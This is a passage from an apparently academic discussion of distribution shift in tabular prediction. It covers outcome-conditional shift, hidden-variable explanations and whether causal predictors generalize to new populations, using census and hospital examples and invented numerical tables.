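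These results are useful for adapting a model, but they aren't evidence that embeddings recover hidden variables. The language model's only input about a person is the record, so its embedding can't show whether that person has a certificate the record doesn't mention. It can add general knowledge, such as that two job titles describe similar work, which may help the network learn more from each new case. Further training can also correct for a changed relationship whatever the cause, so its success doesn't support the hidden-variable explanation over others.

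Zeng and colleagues also added information about each state, including text about its economy from Wikipedia and background written by GPT-4, with mixed results. When they also trained on target cases, the Wikipedia text raised the average score for health insurance by 1.4 points but lowered it for the same-address task. Without target cases, it helped for income and hurt for same address. One likely reason is that everyone in a state gets the same text, so a network trained on a single state can't learn how a different economy would affect incomes. Training on many states might make such descriptions more useful.

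### Changed rules, measurements and behavior

Cai and colleagues list unrecorded confounders, changes in measurement error, and changes in user behavior as reasons for outcome-conditional shift. Rule changes can also cause it, especially when the outcome depends on a law or policy. In all of these cases, knowing more about each person may not help.

Suppose one state gives public health insurance to everyone who earns less than $18,000, while another sets the limit at $9,000. A person who earns $12,000 has insurance in the first state but not in the second. Asking about that person's health, family or education would not explain the difference. An analyst could instead use each state's rules to create a feature for whether a person's income is below the local limit. A model trained on that feature in one state could work in the other, but the analyst would get the limits from the law rather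 than from a larger survey.

Measurement can change while the people and their circumstances stay the same. If one hospital counts planned returns as readmissions and another doesn't, patients with identical risks will have different recorded outcomes. Covariates can change in the same way. Singh and colleagues, for example, found that hospitals counted emergency visits differently. Adding features to a model might hide the problem in the data at hand, but the proper fix is to make the definitions agree.

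Changes in behavior are harder to distinguish from changes in hidden variables. If remote work becomes normal, people with the same jobs and families may start moving house more often. An analyst could call this a change in a hidden variable, "willingness to move", but would have no way to record that variable before people move.

If U can be any variable, the hidden-variable equation fits any change in the relationship between X and Y. For example, if the source and target are different states and U is the state a person lives in, then P(Y | X, U) is the same in both populations by definition. This U is useless for prediction, because everyone in the source has one value of U and everyone in the target has another, so the source contains no information about how X relates to Y at the target's value. The hidden-variable explanation is testable only when someone names a variable that varies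 within the source.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

An analyst with a specific variable in mind can use the product formula to make a prediction and check it. In the certificate example, the analyst might find from source data that having a certificate raises the chance of employment by 40 points, and from a survey of the target, without any employment data, that certificates are 40 points more common among similar people. The formula then predicts a 16-point rise in the employment rate. If the rate in the target rises by 30 points instead, something else must account for at least part of the rise. This is a stronger test than adding a variable and seeing whether the drop shrinks, because the analyst commits to the size of the effect before seeing the target's outcomes.

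If no candidate is available, it is still possible to ask how strong a hidden variable would have to be. Lin and colleagues do this for language models. They assume that a model's average loss is the same in source and target among cases that match on both the text and the omitted variables. The error from reweighting on the observed information alone is then at most

ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

σ and ν come from the data. σ is the typical size of the variation in loss that the observed information doesn't explain, and ν is larger when the two populations overlap less. The other three quantities describe the omitted variables. C_Y² is the share of this unexplained variation that they would explain, C_D² measures how much they would add to the differences between the populations, and ρ, which is at most 1, measures how closely these two effects coincide.

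With outcomes from the target, Lin and colleagues can calculate how strong omitted variables would have to be to explain the gap between actual and predicted error. Suppose the actual error rate is 10 percentage points higher than reweighting predicts, σ is 0.45 and ν is 1.2. Then ρ × C_Y × C_D must be at least 0.10/0.54, or about 0.19. Even if ρ is 1, omitted variables with C_Y equal to C_D would have to explain about 19% of the remaining variation in loss. If the most important recorded variable explains only 3%, a hidden variable that strong seems unlikely, and a change in rules or measurement deserves more attention. The calculation can't rule out a hidden variable, though, because it assumes that omitted variables are responsible.

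The pattern of the change also provides evidence. A new eligibility rule should affect people between the old limit and the new one, starting on the date it takes effect. A change in measurement should coincide with new equipment, a new questionnaire or different code for extracting the data. A hidden variable that varies within the source should have detectable effects there too. For example, if certificates explain the difference between two states, source counties with more certificates should already have higher employment among people with the same records. None of these patterns is conclusive, since a new rule and a change in the workforce can happen at the same time, but checking documents and dates is often cheaper than running a new survey.

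A smaller outcome term is weaker evidence than it seems, even when the total drop shrinks too. Here is an invented version of the Puerto Rican case, for a group of people with the same records apart from their English:

| Quantity | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Share with limited English | 10% | 90% |
| Earn over $50,000, limited English | 20% | 15% |
| Earn over $50,000, fluent English | 60% | 15% |
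| Accuracy without the English feature | 56% | 15% |
| Accuracy with the English feature | 62% | 78% |

Without English proficiency as a feature, the model predicts a high income for everyone in the group, and the outcome term is 41 points. With it, the model predicts a low income for people with limited English. Replacing the covariates first then gives an outcome term of exactly zero, because a small improvement for the 90% with limited English offsets a large loss for the 10% who are fluent. English makes no difference to income in the target, where wages are low for everyone, so an analyst would be wrong to conclude from the zero that English proficiency explains the lower incomes there. The feature helps only because limited English is associated with low income in the source and is common in the target, and many other features could have the same effect.

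DISDE would give an outcome term of 20 points here, because its shared population has equal numbers of fluent people and people with limited English. The most informative check, however, is to compare the chance of a high income in the source and the target among people with the same English proficiency and the same other features. If English proficiency accounts for the shift, the two chances should be about equal. In this example, fluent people have a 60% chance in the source and 15% in the target, so English proficiency doesn't account for the shift.

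A variable could pass even that check without being a cause. In the certificate example, owning tools nearly passes because it closely tracks having a certificate in both populations, yet giving everyone tools wouldn't create any jobs. This may not matter for a prediction model, as long as tool ownership keeps tracking certificates. But a government deciding whether to pay for tools or for training would need evidence about what happens when people receive one or the other.

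## What outcome-conditional shift implies for causal predictors

Many researchers expect causal predictors, models that use only features believed to cause the outcome, to stay reliable in new populations. For example, smoking should damage lungs in much the same way everywhere, while the link between lung disease and a particular prescription depends on local prescribing habits. The large outcome terms in census data don't necessarily contradict this expectation, because they describe how the outcome relates to all of the recorded features, not just its causes.

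### When the relationship with the causes stays fixed

Peters and colleagues state the idea as an assumption about a set of features, S. In every population,

Y = g(X_S, ε),

where X_S stands for the features in S, and ε for everything else that affects the outcome. The features may have any distribution. But g must be the same function in every population, and ε must have the same distribution everywhere and be independent of X_S. Together, these conditions mean that the distribution of Y given X_S never changes.

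They prove that the direct causes of Y form such a set in linear models, provided the populations differ only by interventions on variables other than Y. Indirect causes, or only some of the direct ones, may not be enough. The basic version of the result also assumes that no hidden variables affect both Y and its causes.

Ordinary events can break every one of these conditions:

| Condition | An event that breaks it |
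|---|---|
| The set contains all the direct causes | The target's residents have more education, which the records omit |
| The causes in the set are direct | Hospitals change how they treat patients with asthma, which changes how asthma affects survival |
| No hidden variable affects both the causes and the outcome | An economic boom changes people's occupations and raises pay within each occupation |
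| Nothing changes how the outcome arises | A state changes its eligibility rules for food stamps |
| Entry into the data doesn't depend on the outcome | The target includes only people whose symptoms brought them to a hospital |
| The records mean the same thing in both populations | A hospital replaces its information system |

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) recounts a real case from earlier research. Hospitals used to send pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, and the aggressive treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. A model trained on those records could therefore treat asthma as a sign of low risk. If doctors relied on the model to decide whom to treat at home, patients with asthma would lose the care that had protected them.

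In the other case, models trained on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 predicted much worse when the hospital's information system changed in 2008. Models that used broader clinical concepts, which group different measurements of the same bodily quantity, still predicted surprisingly well. Nastl and Hardt suggest that this may support causal modeling if the concepts reflect causal relationships. But grouping the measurements would have undone much of the change in how they were recorded, whether or not the concepts were causal.

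In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) explain why one might expect the relationship between causes and outcome to stay fixed. They assume that the process by which a cause produces its effect carries no information about how common each value of the cause is. They find this plausible for "a mechanism of nature that does not care what we feed into it", such as the splicing of genetic sequences, which may work the same way in several species even though the sequences differ. Laws and labor markets fit this assumption less well. A state that suddenly has many more poor residents may tighten its rules for public assistance, so a change in the causes would also change the mechanism.

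### When using only the causes helps

In an invented example, a disease affects 70% of smokers and 20% of nonsmokers, and half of each population smokes. The records show who smokes and who takes a medicine for the disease. In the source population, 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people take it. The best model in the source predicts illness for everyone who takes the medicine and is wrong 10% of the time. The best model that uses only smoking predicts illness for smokers and is wrong 25% of the time.

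Suppose first that only the share of smokers changes. The relationship between the disease and the two features stays the same, because

P(ill | smoking, medicine) ∝ P(ill | smoking) × P(medicine | illness status),

and neither factor on the right has changed. The best predictor that uses every feature therefore remains the best wherever the two populations overlap. A model limited to the causes can't beat it, because extra information never makes the best possible prediction worse. If 80% of the target smokes, the model that uses the medicine is still wrong 10% of the time, compared with 28% for the model that uses only smoking.

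Selecting only causal features does not help in this case, even if the relationship between the outcome and the recorded causes has changed. That relationship can change when a cause is unrecorded and another feature is a proxy for it. The outcome's relationship to the full set of features is then more stable than its relationship to the recorded causes alone.

Now suppose that fewer ill people take the medicine, perhaps because its price has risen, while smoking affects health exactly as before. The relationship with all of the features changes, but the relationship with the cause does not:

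| Ill people who take the medicine | Error using smoking and medicine | Error using smoking alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (source) | 10% | 25% |
| 70% | 19% | 25% |
| 30% | 37% | 25% |

Outcome-conditional shift is the case in which a causal predictor can do better, but only if the shift is large enough. The model that uses the medicine starts 15 points ahead of the causal predictor and stays ahead until the share of ill people who take the medicine falls below about 57%.

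If both relationships change, the guarantee no longer holds and either model may do better. Suppose a new treatment cuts the disease rate among smokers from 70% to 30%, and medicine use among ill and healthy people does not change. The smoking model is then wrong 45% of the time, but the medicine model is still wrong only 10% of the time, because medicine use still indicates illness, whatever the cause. If the disease rate among smokers instead falls to 60% and only 30% of ill people take the medicine, the smoking model does better, with an error rate of 30% against 34%.

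According to *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, a causal predictor that uses all of the causes has the smallest worst-case squared error over all shifts that preserve the outcome's mechanism, provided some standard conditions hold. Similarly, in the example, the smoking model's error rate stays at 25% however use of the medicine changes, while the other model would be wrong every time if all healthy people and no ill people took it. But the smoking model is 15 points less accurate in the source, which makes it a poor choice if extreme shifts never occur.

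### Repeating the decomposition with the causes alone

When the share of ill people taking the medicine falls to 30%, the error rate of the model that uses both features rises by 27 points. A decomposition that replaces the covariates first assigns 1.7 of these points to the covariate term and 25.3 to the outcome term. The same decomposition of the smoking model gives an outcome term of zero. So a large outcome term for a model that uses all features doesn't by itself refute causal invariance. To test it, an analyst has to repeat the decomposition with only the causal features.

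The analyst has to decompose the loss of a model that uses only the causes. If the analyst dropped the medicine from the covariates but kept the original model, the outcome term would be the full 27 points, because that model's errors among smokers rise when fewer ill smokers take the medicine.

WhyShift's counts are based on all of the recorded features, so they can't be used to answer this question. Nastl and Hardt's study is more relevant. In all 16 of its prediction tasks, 14 of them from TableShift, models that used all the features were more accurate in both source and target than models that used only the causal ones.

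They labeled a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. A broader set of "arguably causal" features also includes those that may affect the outcome and those that both affect it and are affected by it. In the income task, the causal features are age, sex, race and place of birth. Education and occupation are only arguably causal, because people need money for tuition and may choose their work partly based on other income.

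Given this caution about labels, the causal set is a poor test of the theory. It omits education and occupation, which surely affect pay directly, and includes place of birth, which probably affects pay mostly through schooling and jobs, so Peters and colleagues' result offers no guarantee for it. The arguably causal set is a fairer test, but it contains 15 of the 23 features in the income task and 25 of the 28 in the food-stamp task. When nearly every feature is a plausible cause, an outcome term for all the features already gives a good deal of information about the causes.

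*When Shift Happens* used the same labels to estimate, for each set of features, how much the relationship between the outcome and each model's learned features changes. The estimated change was smaller for the larger set in 89% to 94% of the comparisons, depending on the training method. This is the opposite of the pattern in which causal predictors perform better. But the estimates came from the same software that produced impossible values for the full set of covariates, so even their direction is uncertain.

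Nastl and Hardt also ran a more direct test, the invariant causal prediction method that Peters and colleagues developed. It checks sets of features for invariance across the training populations and returns only the features common to every set that passes. It identified causes in only one of the six tasks where they could run it. The empty results in the other five are consistent with invariance failing in these data, but they could have other explanations. Two sets may both pass but share no features. With samples as large as the 121,154 people in the income task, the method may also reject a set because of a change too small to matter for prediction.

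### Measuring shift one feature at a time

Nastl and Hardt's appendix charts "concept shift" for individual features. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) took the charts for the three tasks with the largest accuracy gaps between causal and all-feature models, and colored the features by Nastl and Hardt's labels. Oddly, many of the largest shifts belonged to features labeled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulty with seeing or thinking in the health insurance task. Many features without a causal label showed little or no shift.

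Machlanski and colleagues infer that the causal labels are wrong or that hidden variables confound the relationships. Based on the charts, they also think using every feature worked better because the other features gave the models stable signals.

The measure can't support either inference. Gardner and colleagues, who introduced it for TableShift, compute it as follows:

1. Train a neural network on the source.
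2. Feed it the features of source and target cases, and record the activations (the numbers it computes) in one of its layers.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets of activations from their averages, variances and correlations.

None of these steps uses outcomes from the target, so the measure responds to a change in X but can't detect a change in Y given X. For a single activation, the distance is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the activation is 1 for people born in New England and 0 for everyone else. If 10% of the source and 60% of the target were born there, the distance is 0.5² + (0.49 − 0.30)² = 0.29, even if birthplace has the same relationship with income in both populations. If the mix of birthplaces were the same but New Englanders' incomes had halved in the target, the distance would be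 zero.

Across the TableShift tasks, this measure has a correlation of 0.99 with Gardner and colleagues' measure of covariate shift, but two intensive-care tasks with values in the tens of billions produce almost all of that correlation. The correlation is therefore a weaker argument than the definition of the measure. Gardner and colleagues describe their measures as approximate and warn that they can't show directly whether a given kind of shift causes a drop in performance.

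The way the tasks divide people probably explains some of the largest values. The income task tests models in New England after training them on other US regions, so birthplaces are bound to differ. The health insurance task divides people by disability status, so difficulty with seeing or thinking will be far more common in one population than the other. The task designers created these covariate shifts, which don't show whether disability affects insurance differently in the two populations.

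Even a measure that used target outcomes would mislead if it were computed for one feature at a time, because invariance concerns all of the causes together. When a chart shows only one cause, the others act as hidden variables, and a change in them can look like a change in how that cause affects the outcome.

The opposite error, missing a real change, is also possible. Suppose a machine works in the source only when its two switches are in different positions, and in the target only when they are in the same position. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other, the machine works half the time for either position of either switch in both the source and the target, so a chart of single features would show no change even though the mechanism has reversed.

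Nastl and Hardt's ablation tests are better evidence that some non-causal features stay useful. They removed non-causal features one at a time and measured accuracy in the target domain. In the income task, accuracy fell significantly without marital status or insurance through an employer, so what the model had learned from those features in other regions still helped in New England.

### Why the causal models lost

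Nastl and Hardt argue that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data like these, so their results don't contradict it. They cite research in which smaller classes seem to have improved learning much more in Tennessee than in California. If a cause has different effects in different places, even a complete and correct list of causes won't make a model reliable everywhere.

Another possible explanation is that some features were wrongly labeled as causal or non-causal. Nastl and Hardt tested this by removing each causal feature in turn, adding single features to the arguably causal set, and trying 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. Apart from a few subsets in one task, none of these feature sets clearly outperformed the full set. A single wrong label is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The checks are less informative about several wrong labels, because 500 subsets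 are a small fraction of those possible, which number about 8 million in the income task alone. The checks also can't address confounding by unrecorded variables, and Machlanski and colleagues consider such confounding common.

The exceptional task was predicting whether students at new schools would answer a question correctly. In Gardner and colleagues' results, the accuracy of one of the best models fell from 94% to 59%. Removing the feature that records which skill a question tests improved accuracy at the new schools, although the skill almost certainly affects whether a student answers correctly. Nastl and Hardt report that the mix of skills differs greatly between schools, so the models may have had too few examples of some skills. Invariance wouldn't prevent this, because a model can't use a stable relationship that it has too little data to learn.

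A third explanation is that the shifts were too mild to penalize the non-causal features. Machlanski and colleagues illustrate it with a simulation:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, a and b are fixed coefficients, and the noise has a variance of 1. They trained linear models with s = 1. When s stayed at 1 in the test data, the model that used every feature did better. When s became −1, which reverses the relationship between r and y, the model that used only x did better.

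The size of the change matters as much as its direction. If b·r has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and is independent of x, the expected squared errors with plenty of data are:

| Value of s in the target | All features: 1 + (1 − s)² | Only x: 1 + s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.09 | 1.49 |
| 0.3 | 1.49 | 1.09 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

Using only x is better whenever s is below one half, so the relationship has to lose more than half its strength but doesn't have to reverse. The equation is an odd illustration of causal theory because, read literally, it makes r a cause of y too, and changing s changes the mechanism that produces y. The simulation shows the advantage of using stable features, whether or not they are causal.

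Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, which have a clearer causal structure, shifted the outcome, the features or the confounders by varying amounts. Using every feature worked best unless the shift affected only the effects of the outcome, and even then the causal features did better only when the shift was strong. The real data fit this pattern. In all five tasks that included effects of the outcome, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the target, although in two tasks the effects did extremely badly on their own.

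They also suggest that the best predictor may be the same everywhere because the populations are reweightings of one another. This is true if the weights depend only on the covariates, but not if they depend on the outcome, as when spam becomes rarer. The outcome terms between single states are large, so their suggestion can't be the whole explanation for census data, although TableShift's regional tasks have much smaller drops.

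The three explanations can all be partly right, but they imply different results. The outcome term for a model that uses only the causes should be close to zero if the shifts were mild, and large if the assumptions fail or the causal set is wrong. The published accuracy comparisons don't distinguish between these possibilities, because a causal model can be less accurate than its competitors in either case.

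### Using causal knowledge less strictly

An invariant set of features can include effects of the outcome as well as its causes. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms in populations with different skin tones. One symptom looks different on different skin, so its relationship with the disease changes. If the other symptom's relationship with the disease stays the same, the two causes plus that symptom are also an invariant set, and probably predict better than the causes alone. But an analyst may not know whether that relationship has changed.

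Some outcomes from the target can settle this. Kostin and colleagues study linear regression models that analysts fit to source data using different candidate sets of features. They prove that, with enough source data and limits on the covariate shift, a careful selection method can match the best candidate if the others are worse by at least roughly

log(number of candidates) / (number of target cases).

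If two candidates differ by less than that margin, no method can reliably tell which is better. Halving the difference between them therefore doubles the number of target cases needed to tell them apart. Large shifts tend to create large differences between candidates, so causal knowledge is most useful when the populations differ a lot. When the candidates perform almost equally well, choosing the wrong one reduces performance only slightly.

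*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* uses data from many training populations to learn which changes in the covariates signal that a non-causal feature has become unreliable, so it doesn't need outcomes from the target population. If a feature becomes noisier, for example, its variance rises and its correlation with the known causes weakens, and the method can drop it for the new population. This improved predictions in simulations and two applications, though the gains for census income were small. The method can't distinguish a harmless shift from a harmful one if both change the covariates in the same way.

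*CAFE* (2026) reports a more favorable result on census data. Its method uses approximate causal structure to guide the construction of new features, but doesn't limit the model to causes. The models kept 91% to 95% of their original performance when they moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, features built by a correlation-based method did worse than the raw features. This is some evidence that causal knowledge can help on real tabular data, but it doesn't show that the relationship between the outcome and its causes stayed the same.
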